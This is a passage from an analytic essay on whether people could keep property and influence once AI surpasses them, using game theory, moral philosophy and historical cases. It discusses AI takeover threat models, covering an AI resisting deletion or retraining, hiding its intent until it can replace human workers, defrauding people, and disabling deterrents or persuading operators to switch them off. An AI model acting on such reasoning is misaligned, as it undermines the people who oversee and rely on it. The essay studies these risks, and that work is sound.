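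The clearest test of whether the person or the machine controls a hybrid is what happens when they disagree. If the machine part predicts the person's choice correctly 99.9% of the time, asking the person makes a difference only in the remaining 0.1%. In those cases, the machine has to obey the person even though its own much better judgement is that the person is probably making a mistake. A machine that reliably did this would already be under human control, and the person could direct it with a keyboard instead of merging with it. So merging can't replace the work of making AI safe, because it depends on that work having succeeded.

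### Emulations: faster, but easy to copy

An emulation wouldn't have the same speed limit, because it wouldn't run on neurons. At 1,000 times normal speed, an emulation of a person who produces 10 bits per second would produce 10,000, and a year of thought would take less than nine hours. Waiting one minute for a reply would feel like about 17 hours.

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much biological detail the emulation must include, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that running one in real time would take about 10¹⁸ flops if a model of neurons and their signals is enough, and about 10²² if the model must include detailed electrical activity inside each cell. Restrepo puts the combined capacity of all the world's computers in early 2023 at 10²¹ flops. That would have been enough for 1,000 emulations in real time, or one at 1,000 times normal speed,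 if the low estimate is right, but not enough for even one in real time if the high estimate is right.

Storage is a smaller problem. Zheng and Meister estimate that recording the strength of every connection in a brain would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Anyone who could run one emulation could therefore make more copies at little cost beyond hardware and electricity.

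In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson suggests that if human brains could be emulated, employers would copy the few hundred most productive people many times, and competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of running an emulation. The growth models give much the same result when the copies are AI programs.

Emulations would also have to compete with AI designed for the job. According to very rough guesses in *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, a human brain uses at least 10,000 times as much computation as a language model to do an hour of routine office work. An emulation would be too expensive to compete for that work, even if its wage covered only its electricity. It could be edited to use less computation or want less rest, but each edit would make it a little less like the person it came from.

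Copying would also raise political problems. If each emulation had a vote, someone with enough hardware could win an election by copying themselves. But if emulations couldn't vote, people who moved into a computer would lose the standing that merging with AI was supposed to preserve.

Emulation is also likely to arrive too late to give people leverage, because at the current pace of brain mapping, superintelligence seems likely to come first. A superintelligent AI might then solve the remaining problems quickly, but people would have to rely on it, or whoever controlled it, to share the result.

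### Whether the result would still be human

Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even the future Altman hopes for would mean the extinction of our species. Whether this is right depends on what one wants to survive. If it is the biological species, then it would be extinct in a world of emulations, however happy they were. Altman himself says we will be the first species to design its own descendants, and parents don't usually regard their children's lives as their own survival.

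Many people care more about whether they themselves would go on living. On that question, Kurzweil's gradual replacement is easier to accept than a scan. If a machine took over one neuron's work at a time and the person noticed no change, it would be hard to say when the person died. But small steps can add up to a complete change, so even if no single step is fatal, the person at the end may not be the one who started.

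Brain scanning makes the problem of personal identity harder to avoid. If technicians made two emulations of the same brain, both would remember the same childhood, but they would be two people, so they couldn't both be the original. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity isn't what matters in survival, and that it is enough for someone in the future to have the right kind of continuity with our memories and character. On his view, making two copies could be about as good as surviving. Someone who thinks that a person is a living body would say that the scan killed the patient and that neither emulation is the same person.

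Asking the emulation could not settle this. Whether or not it was conscious, an accurate copy would say that it felt like the same person, because that is what the original would have said.

Even Parfit's view helps only people who have something continuous with them in the future. If companies made emulations of a few hundred exceptional workers, as Hanson expects, those workers might have survived in the sense that matters to Parfit. The other eight billion people would still need the emulations, or the AI, to have some reason to treat them well.

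## Game theory and moral theory: why a stronger party might keep a bargain

People who can't compete with a superintelligence or become one need it to have some reason to leave them what they own and keep its deals with them. Game theorists study when doing so would serve the stronger party's own interests, and moral philosophers study what it would owe people even if it didn't.

### The basic comparison

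A stronger party does better to go on dealing with a weaker one as long as

*T* > *pR* − *c*,

where *T* is the value to it of all future cooperation, *R* is what it could seize, *p* is its chance of success and *c* is what the conflict would cost it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes much the same comparison in words: creatures able to take people's property would seem to do so if the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more than anything people might produce with it.

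Suppose an AI gains 10 units a year from dealing with people and discounts the future at 5% a year, so the present value of those dealings, *T*, is about 200. Suppose also that human property, *R*, is worth 500 to it, that it has an even chance of winning a conflict, and that it would lose 100 in the fighting whether or not it won. Attacking is then worth 0.5 × 500 − 100 = 150, which is less than *T*, so the AI keeps the bargain. The table holds *R* at 500 and varies the other values.

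| | *T* | *p* | *c* | *pR* − *c* | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 50% | 100 | 150 | Keep the bargain |
| Better chance of winning | 200 | 70% | 100 | 250 | Attack |
| Cheaper conflict | 200 | 50% | 40 | 210 | Attack |
| Less to gain from people | 100 | 50% | 100 | 150 | Attack |
| All three changes, taken further | 10 | 99% | 5 | 490 | Attack |

As AI becomes more capable, its reasons to keep a bargain with people are likely to weaken, because it would win a conflict more easily, lose less in winning, and have less use for what people can do.

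The inequality also leaves out the options between honest trade and war. A commenter on *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage*, a post expressing the hope that trade will keep AI friendly, points out that an AI might do better by manipulating or defrauding people. This could let it take their property without fighting them.

### Dependence on people

Today the inequality holds comfortably, because AI can't run for long without the people who make its chips and keep its power stations going. Whether those people could use this to win good terms depends partly on which side can wait longer. People need to eat every day, while an AI with spare parts and a solar farm could keep running through a long strike. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two parties take turns proposing how to divide a gain, and each round of delay makes the gain worth less to them. If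 a round of delay reduces the gain's value by 10% for people and 1% for the AI, and the AI makes the first offer, the AI keeps about 92% of the gain.

The strikers would also have to act together. If the AI could replace any one crew with another, it could play the crews off against each other. A few irreplaceable specialists would have much more bargaining power, but they might use it only for themselves.

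The bigger weakness is that dependence on humans gives an AI a reason only to delay an attack. If it planned to take over once robots could replace human workers, until then it would behave exactly like an AI that meant to cooperate forever.

### Letting AI own property and make contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing the law to make peace more advantageous. They are mainly concerned with AIs of very roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours, and which could threaten people but couldn't win a conflict without risk.

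Under current law, such an AI is somebody's property. If it shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can't achieve its own goals if the owner deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist, and the owner can expect the government to help stop it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side can either attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes switching the AI off. In each cell, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is people's.

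| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be deleted.

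Under Salib and Goldstein's version of a right not to be deleted, people may still make the AI work for them, but they would be safe only as long as they went on exploiting it. The AI gets 1,500 by obeying an exploitative owner and 1,000 by rebelling, so it obeys. If the owner became kinder and left it alone, the AI could get 5,000 by attacking but only 3,000 by living in peace.

Humans and AIs can't just sign a contract not to fight, because no court would be left to enforce it if one side broke it. But a court can enforce a contract to swap a vaccine for computing time. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damage, as companies can. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all deals. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

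That total gives a deal in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more deals, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. With one deal a day, the AI would have to discount the future by less than about 20% a year, and with one deal a year, it would have to be almost perfectly patient. The discount also has to include the risk that trade stops for another reason, such as people having nothing left to sell.

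The model also understates what an attacker would gain, since the winner gets 5,000 once and nothing afterwards. An AI that had seized the world's power stations could go on using them. If they earned it 4 in each round and trade earned it 3, trade would never catch up. A commenter on *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage* makes a similar point with two people on a desert island that has just enough food for both. Neither gains by killing the other, and both gain by cooperating. But if one of them is an alien that can split into two copies, it has a reason to kill the human and feed a copy instead once it is more productive than the human. The author replied that the alien wouldn't risk a serious injury unless it was sure of an easy win, but conceded that a highly superintelligent system could be sure of one.

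Even when long-run trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to trust the other, because a side that cooperates while the other attacks gets nothing. If trade is worth 6,000 in total, cooperating is the better choice only when the other side is at least 50% likely to cooperate too. The required likelihood falls to 10% if trade is worth 14,000 and rises to 99.9% if it is worth 5,001. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak and people could take everything AIs produce. By sharing it instead, people would be giving up something they could have kept, which would make their good faith believable.

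Research on people supports the link between trade and peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that trade can reduce conflict between groups of humans, but much weaker evidence about how trade would affect a party that could replace the other's labour with a copy of itself.

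Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails in some cases. Like Noah Smith, they rely on AI being short of something that people don't need, such as chips. An AI short of energy would have a reason to seize the power supply and let people starve. They also think giving an AI rights would make no difference if it were strong enough to win while losing almost nothing.

They also use an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side then expects to end up with 40%, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%. By the same arithmetic, a deal is still possible when one side is far stronger. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1%, it would expect about 98%, and people could keep at most 2% by agreement. In a world thousands of times richer, 2% could give people a very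 comfortable living. But the AI would have to believe that people wouldn't use their share against it, and people would have to believe that the AI wouldn't take the rest once it became even stronger.

Property and contracts could also help an AI become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights would give it something to lose, so the law could impose duties on it, such as reporting how it uses its computing power and not improving itself without human oversight. This answer is sensible, but it depends on keeping AI from becoming powerful enough to ignore people. The proposal is therefore more promising for getting through a dangerous period than for living with superintelligence.

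### One law for AIs and people

Robin Hanson thinks people could be safe among far more capable robots without having anything to offer them. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he expects almost all the money paid for work to go eventually to robots or their owners. People would then live on what they owned. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares their position to that of retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees don't expect to have many skills to sell, so they mostly care whether the locals are law-abiding enough to respect their property. If the robots relied on the same law to keep the peace among themselves, they would have a reason to leave that law in place.

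Hanson cares much less about what the robots value. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if AI systems valued scientific progress and were neutral about human existence, we couldn't expect humans to survive in the long run. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson calls this concern an unhealthy obsession with the values of foreigners. Matthew Barnett takes a similar view of the law, and expects that people will peacefully become economically obsolete.

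In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive explains why an AI might defend the property of people it has no use for. He refers to the pastor Martin Niemöller, who did not object when the Nazis discriminated against Jews and turned against the Nazis only when they targeted members of his own church. An AI that helped expropriate humans would have to wonder which group might be next.

How far this fear protects people depends on how much they own. Suppose people own a share *s* of everything, and dividing it among the AIs would raise each AI's chance of later losing everything. Taking the property would be worth it only if that chance rose by less than *s*. A rise of one percentage point is enough to cancel the gain if people own 1% of all property, but it takes a rise of 90 points if they own 90%. So the argument is fairly strong for a future in which people own only a small share, and weak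 for the earlier years when they still own nearly everything.

The argument also assumes that the AIs couldn't agree on where to stop. Guive says that property rights come from the logic of coordination games, in which everyone wants to follow whatever rule everyone else follows. But such games usually have more than one stable solution. AIs could also follow the clear rule "Respect the property of every AI and of no human" without worrying about one another, as people can eat cattle without fearing that they will be next. AIs that were copies with the same goals might not need property law. The argument works best if there are many AIs with different goals, some of them barely more capable than people, so that no obvious line separates the owners who matter from those who don't.

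*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* moves from the assumption that law would protect people only while AI was about as weak as they were to partial agreement with Hanson's view. Even then, the law might protect people's titles to property without protecting their standard of living. Governments can tax land heavily or force owners to sell it, and an owner who doesn't understand a contract can lose a house without anyone breaking the law.

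### Reputation, information and backup

An AI might also keep its word to people so that others would trust it, whether those were rival AIs, its own later versions, or aliens it might meet one day. This would matter only if they saw its treatment of people as a sign of how it would treat them. Customers worry when a company cheats other customers, but not when it poisons ants, so reputation would protect people if other AIs saw them as fellow customers. AIs that could inspect one another's code would have a better way to decide whom to trust, and would rely less on how each had treated humans.

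An AI might also find people interesting to study, since they are the only known species to have built a technological civilisation. But it would have to collect the knowledge only once, and it wouldn't need all eight billion people to do so. After vaccination eradicated smallpox, governments kept the virus in two high-security laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. An AI that valued people for information might preserve them in roughly the same way.

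The pseudonymous writer A. Nobody suggests that an AI might keep people as emergency caretakers. A severe solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse could disable computers and robots at the same time but leave human bodies unharmed. The same principle made people useful to a more accurate AI in some experiments, because the two made different mistakes.

According to A. Nobody, an AI is unlikely to keep people as a backup, since it could almost certainly design its own backup systems and would need people as an extra one at most. It would want only a small population, because every additional person uses resources and might rebel, so it would control how many children people had. It would probably keep them contented by raising them to depend on it and to fear life without it. It would also need to trust the caretakers to switch it back on, which is hard to arrange with people who remember being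 free. So even if the backup argument succeeds, it saves the species but very few of the people alive today.

### The power to do damage

People can deter a war without being able to win it. Retreating armies have burned their own crops to deny them to the enemy. Salib and Goldstein suggest a similar tactic, an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over, which would hurt AI more than people. An off switch that worked only some of the time would also help by lowering the AI's chance of success.

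The inequality shows roughly how much damage people would have to threaten to deter an attack. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning a conflict, would lose only 5 by fighting, and could seize 500 if it won. If cooperation were worth 200 to it, it would attack unless people could destroy about 59% of what it wanted. If cooperation were worth only 10, they would have to be able to destroy about 97%.

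For the threat to work, the AI would also have to be unable to find and disable the system, or to persuade its operators to disable it. The threat would give the AI a reason to try this before anything else. A device that can wreck the world's chip factories can also go off by accident, or fall into the hands of someone with a grievance. This kind of leverage could work for a while against an AI only somewhat stronger than people, but a superintelligence would probably be better at defeating such systems than people are at building them.

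### A small amount of kindness

None of this would be needed if the AI cared about people even slightly. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making language models do what people want, has argued that an AI that took over might well spare humanity because it cared a little. Leaving people alone would take so little of the AI's resources, as Yudkowsky's own sunlight figures show, that even a tiny concern would be enough. Humans often care a little about weaker creatures, and AI systems learn from human writing, so they might pick up some of the same concern. In April 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%.

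Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't think this is likely to save us. An AI could acquire many values that resemble kindness without wanting what people want for themselves. It might like minds that are easy to please and replace people with those. It might preserve people as recordings, or breed them into something it liked better, as people bred wolves into pugs. He thinks concern for existing people, on their own terms, is a very specific value, and AI training isn't precise enough to produce it.

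In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky says that the billionaire Bernard Arnault wouldn't send a stranger $77. But in 2019 Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame, nearly three million times as much. This supports Christiano's case, since it is quite normal for a very rich person to spend a small part of a fortune on something that brings in no profit. Soares also has a point, because Arnault chose the cathedral himself, and the many strangers who would have liked $77 got nothing.

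Kindness would be least reliable during a takeover, when sparing people would be risky because they could still switch the AI off or build a rival to it. An AI that would leave people alone once it was secure might kill many of them before then. Christiano's two figures allow for takeovers that most people survive. It is hard to justify much more confidence than that in either direction, because nobody knows how to measure a concern of one part in a billion in a system that doesn't exist yet.

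### Yudkowsky and Soares's case that nothing on the list is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people could not count on any of these reasons. According to The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they think life on Earth will end if AI companies build AI that is smarter than humans at everything.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how AIs are trained. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in tests, rather than writing its goals in by hand. The two expect this to produce strange preferences that only looked like the intended ones. For almost any such preference, happy and free people are not the best way to satisfy it. The AI can build better workers if it needs work done, and if it values conversation, it can make something that talks exactly the way it likes.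 It would not leave people alone either, because they use matter and energy that it could use and might build a second superintelligence, which could be a real threat to it.

This is a strong argument against relying on usefulness. Labour, information and backup protect people only while people are the most efficient source of them, and an AI that is better at everything will probably find a more efficient one. The argument is weaker against law and kindness, which don't depend on people being the best at anything. Hanson's robots respect human property because they need a rule among themselves, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that superintelligences could make better arrangements with one another that leave people out. That assumption is plausible, but it is a guess. The reply to Christiano is likewise a claim about what training produces, for which present systems provide only indirect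 evidence.

Several weak reasons for restraint might also be enough together, even if none was enough alone. An AI might have a little use for people, a little fear of the precedent, and a little kindness toward them. But as AI grew more capable, people would become both less useful and less dangerous to it, so several of these reasons would weaken together. Of these reasons, only kindness doesn't have to fade as AI gets stronger, and it becomes easier to act on.

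### What a stronger party owes

David Hume considered a very similar problem in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a rational species living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that it could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. In his view, they could have no rights or property and would immediately have to give up anything we wanted.

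Hume reached this conclusion because he thought justice exists to make society possible among people who can help and harm one another. Rules of property are worth keeping when everyone gains from them. With creatures that can't resist, we gain nothing by restraining ourselves, so the rules have no purpose. If people were the weaker species, Hume's view would leave them relying on the superintelligence to feel sympathy, which he called "humanity", and it might not feel any.

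David Gauthier based a moral theory on mutual advantage in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that rational people would accept limits on pursuing their own interests if others did too, because everyone would then be better off. Someone with a settled disposition to keep agreements benefits when others can recognise that disposition, because they will be willing to make agreements with that person.

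Suppose the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, and people make peace only with an AI they believe to be trustworthy. A trustworthy AI gets 3,000, while a treacherous one gets 1,000 if people see through it and 5,000 if they don't. Being trustworthy is therefore the better policy for the AI only if people would detect treachery more than half the time. A superintelligence could presumably fool people much more often than that, so under Gauthier's theory it has little reason to be honest with them, though it might have good reason to be honest with other AIs.

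Gauthier accepted that a morality tied to mutual benefit leaves out animals and people born with very severe disabilities. Critics see this as a sign that the theory is wrong. Allen Buchanan argued in 1990 that a person's basic rights don't depend on being able to contribute, and Martha Nussbaum made a similar case in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). An infant has no skills to sell and can't punish anyone, yet killing one wrongs the infant. A defender of Gauthier can say that infants will contribute later, or that their parents care about them and can bargain for them. But some infants will never be able to contribute, and some have no parents, and nearly everyone believes it would still be wrong to kill them.

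If the critics are right, people would not lose their moral standing by becoming useless. A superintelligence that killed them would wrong them, just as a person who kills an infant wrongs the infant. By the same reasoning, if AI systems can be conscious, their moral claims on us wouldn't depend on what they could do for us or to us. Salib and Goldstein deliberately avoid the question of whether AI systems have such claims, and recommend rights for AI only as a way to keep people safe.

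The argument from infants shows what a stronger party owes, but not whether it will act accordingly. Some Kantian philosophers think any fully rational being would be moved by moral reasons. If they are right, a superintelligence might behave well simply because it understood ethics. Hume thought that reason alone can't move anyone to act, so a mind could understand every moral argument and not care. Human behaviour fits Hume's view better. Many people who believe that farm animals can suffer still eat meat, and people slaughter more than 80 billion farmed land animals a year.

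Moral arguments are more likely to affect the people who own and build AI. Most of them already accept that they have duties to infants and to people who can't work, and they live under laws that enforce some of those duties. If a few companies or governments controlled a superintelligence that obeyed them, the rest of humanity would have a moral claim that those in control understood and might feel bound by. But they would still face the temptation to ignore it that *T* > *pR* − *c* describes.

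## Historical evidence: how people fared when their labour or arms were no longer needed

Whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could safely ignore everyone else. Nobody has been in quite that position, but many rulers, employers and settlers have stopped needing certain groups of people or never needed them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they couldn't run without them. They warn of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as economies and states come to need them less. Voting and shopping give people some deliberate control over institutions. Taking part in institutions gives them more influence, because an institution that runs on human work has to keep its workers alive, reasonably healthy and willing to turn up.

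### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Firms make what people will buy with their wages. As machines take over the work, labour's share of income falls and human customers have less influence over what firms make. Firms also have a reason to let AI decide what to build and who to supply, because those that wait for human managers will be slower than those that don't.

Until now, people have made all culture, so beliefs that left their followers unable to work or raise children tended to disappear along with them. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls this a great point in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which is otherwise mostly critical. If AI wrote most of the songs, news and sermons and did all the work, a belief that was ruinous for people could spread without slowing the economy.

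A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate, so rulers have to keep enough of them reasonably content. If AI generated the state's revenue and did the work of its officials and security forces, a ruler could govern without their consent. Machines ordered to fire on a crowd would do so unless someone had designed them to refuse.

Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. If a state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, those companies would fund most of its budget, which would give them leverage when they lobbied. Voters could insist that the state share the money, but AI would be writing much of what they read. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit compares the usual reassurances to a shell game. People who study the economy expect the state to fix the problem, while others expect culture to keep the state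 in check or economic power to shape culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three become weaker at once when people are needed less.

All of this could happen without an AI seizing power or disobeying anyone. A manager replaces her staff because AI is cheaper, and a minister accepts an AI-drafted budget because it is better than his own. Both get what they asked for, but most people could still end up with no income of their own and a vote that nobody has to respect.

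Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments build schools, roads and courts largely because educated and secure people produce more and pay more tax. If the revenue comes from AI instead, the investment no longer pays. They accept that parents may still want human teachers, but see no reason why anyone with money would fund the schools. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AI as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

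A formula that Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, take from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood shows how quickly the old source of revenue could dry up. The most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national output, is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)),

where *α* is the share of income that goes to capital and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when capital gets 40% of income. It drops to 9.5% when capital gets 90%, and to 1% when capital gets 99%. The state could still be rich, but its money would have to come from whoever owned the machines.

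### Oil states

Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than countries with more varied economies. Many resource-rich countries are rentier states, whose governments get their income mainly from a resource and depend much less on taxing their people's work.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and how democratic they had been five years earlier. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending made people less likely to demand a say in government, and that oil revenue also paid for more repression.

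But Ross was mainly comparing different countries, and the Gulf monarchies might have stayed monarchies without oil. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using records that in some cases went back to 1800. They found that countries didn't generally become less democratic as their oil and mineral income grew, and if anything became more democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that these records combined two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit, so rulers had less to spend. In later decades, after governments had taken control of their oil, oil did seem to hold back democracy. If that is right, the harm comes from rulers getting the money, and the equivalent question for AI is who collects its profits.

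Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been a stable democracy for over sixty years when it found oil in 1969, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per person. The Intelligence Curse quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who finds it hard to say how far countries without Norway's honest bureaucracy and courts could copy it. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but already fairly democratic ones did not. That is encouraging for today's democracies. But only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from oil, and much of the rest depends on people working and spending, so Norway's experience doesn't show what a democracy does once it can manage without its workers.

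Autocracies differ a great deal too. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. (Irwin and colleagues list Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to square with these figures.)

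Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made the comparison, think oil rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar. On this account, Omanis who weren't needed as taxpayers still had leverage because they could revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a state with AI surveillance and armed drones, and point out that a ruler who has bought off his people can always go back to repressing them.

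A reader of *The intelligence curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything. That seems fair, and Oman and Equatorial Guinea are only two countries. The authors replied with research on how a state's sources of revenue shape its institutions. In the 1800s Peru earned so much from guano, the seabird droppings that farmers used as fertiliser, that it abolished a regressive tax in 1855 and put off building a modern tax system. The poor paid less, but the government also had less reason to deal with them. But every rentier state has needed human soldiers and officials, so full automation would go well beyond these cases.

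### Mass armies, taxes and the vote

In a 2010 paper on what people got in return for fighting, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared countries that raised mass armies for the First World War with countries that did not. Top income tax rates rose much further in the countries that mobilised. In the United States, the top rate went from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. They argue that taxing the rich lightly became hard to defend once the state was conscripting poor men to fight. War is also expensive, which would push taxes up without any such bargain. The main evidence comes from two world wars that each hit many countries at once, so there are far fewer independent cases than countries.

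The link with voting is looser. Using data on countries around the world since the Napoleonic Wars, Tony Ingesson and colleagues reported in 2018 that conscription and wider suffrage tended to go together. Britain's 1918 reform, which fits this pattern well, gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19, and took it away from many conscientious objectors for five years. But until 1918 Prussia weighted men's votes by how much tax they paid, although it had conscripted men since 1814. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without asking them to fight. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries, which suggests that governments' fear of their people mattered as well as their need for them.

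The end of mass armies is a better test. The United States ended the draft in 1973 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. Neither took away anyone's vote as a result, even though the need for mass armies had helped people win the vote. But the top American income tax rate fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. Scheve and Stasavage think the end of mass warfare removed the best argument for taxing the rich heavily, though other things changed in those years too. The comparison is limited because both governments still needed former conscripts as workers and taxpayers.

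### Scarce workers and surplus workers

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of England's population in 1348 and 1349. Parliament tried to hold wages down by law in 1351, but labourers' real wages had roughly doubled by the mid-1400s, and serfdom had nearly disappeared by 1500. Historians often cite this as proof that scarce workers gain power.

Being useful gives people leverage only if they can withhold their work. In much of eastern Europe, lords facing a shortage of workers tied them to the land. Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie studied more than 11,000 Bohemian villages in 1757 and found that lords demanded more forced labour where workers were scarcer relative to land. The records cover only one year, so they can't show how coercion changed as labour became scarcer. A 2011 model by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explains how scarcity can lead to either more coercion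 or less. It makes workers more worth coercing, but it also gives them better places to run to. The slave states of the American South are the extreme case. In 1860 the people enslaved there had a market value of around $3 billion, and their owners wouldn't let them go because they were so useful.

Britain's handloom weavers are an example of workers replaced by a machine. About 240,000 of them worked in the cotton trade in the 1820s. Their average weekly pay fell from around 20 shillings in 1806 to a little over 6 by 1830, though prices also fell. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808, and very few of them could vote. When workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

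British workers in general did better than the weavers, but not by much at first. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by only 12%. Wages caught up later in the century, and the weavers' children found work in factories. Both happened because employers still needed people somewhere in the economy, which would no longer be true with superintelligence.

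### People who lived on land that others wanted

Some colonisers wanted people's land more than their labour. In California, the Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870. Disease and hunger caused many of the deaths, but the historian Benjamin Madley has documented about 9,500 to 16,000 killings.

In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the governor Theodor Leutwein objected to exterminating the Herero partly because the colony needed them as labourers and cattle breeders. General Lothar von Trotha overruled him. By a common estimate, German forces killed about 65,000 of the 80,000 Herero between 1904 and 1908, many by driving them into the desert.

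The Cherokee had much of what might protect people who have nothing to sell, including farms, a written constitution, a newspaper and an 1832 US Supreme Court ruling that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. In 1838 federal troops began removing them anyway, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died, according to the usual estimate. Hanson hopes that robots would respect human property because they shared one law with people, but someone would have to enforce that law against those who want to take it.

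Historians choose these cases because something terrible happened, so the cases are weak evidence of how often it happens. Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson made a broader comparison in 2002 and found that, among former colonies, the places with the densest populations in 1500 tend to be poorer today. They argue that Europeans exploited local people where there were many and settled where there were few. But the study doesn't show how the original inhabitants fared, because it uses the income of whoever lives there now. In Australia and the United States, those are mostly the descendants of settlers and later immigrants.

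Colonisers who needed a population's labour had a reason to keep it alive, but not necessarily to treat it well. Spain forced Andean villagers to work in the silver mines of Potosí for over two centuries, and agents of King Leopold of Belgium terrorised people in the Congo to make them collect rubber.

### Working horses

American farmers replaced horses and mules with tractors over about 45 years. The figures are rounded from official farm statistics.

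| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 million | 25,000 |
| 1930 | 19 million | 920,000 |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 8 million | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The number of animals fell by 88%, or just under 5% a year. A herd whose members live for around twenty years shrinks at about that rate if nobody breeds replacements. Farmers did breed some, so slaughter must account for part of the decline. From the 1920s, canneries turned many old workhorses into dog food.

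The horses that remained probably had better lives on average. A horse that pulled a streetcar in the 1880s was usually worn out after four or five years. The American Horse Council, an industry body, counted between 6 and 7 million horses in 2023, and people keep most of them for riding, racing and company. Owners still send some unwanted horses to slaughterhouses in Canada and Mexico.

What happened to horses is better than extermination, but not very comforting as a forecast for people. Humans decided how many horses to keep and which ones could breed. People have the advantage of deciding for themselves whether to have children, but someone stronger could take that away.

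Whales benefited from becoming less useful to people. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, largely for oil. By the time the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced most of what whales supplied. Campaigners cared about whales, and governments now had little to lose economically by agreeing with them.

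### People who are protected without being productive

Pensioners, children and many severely disabled people produce little that anyone would pay for, yet most rich countries spend heavily on them. This is the best historical evidence against the idea that powerful people only look after those they need. But nearly all these people either have leverage themselves or matter to someone who does.

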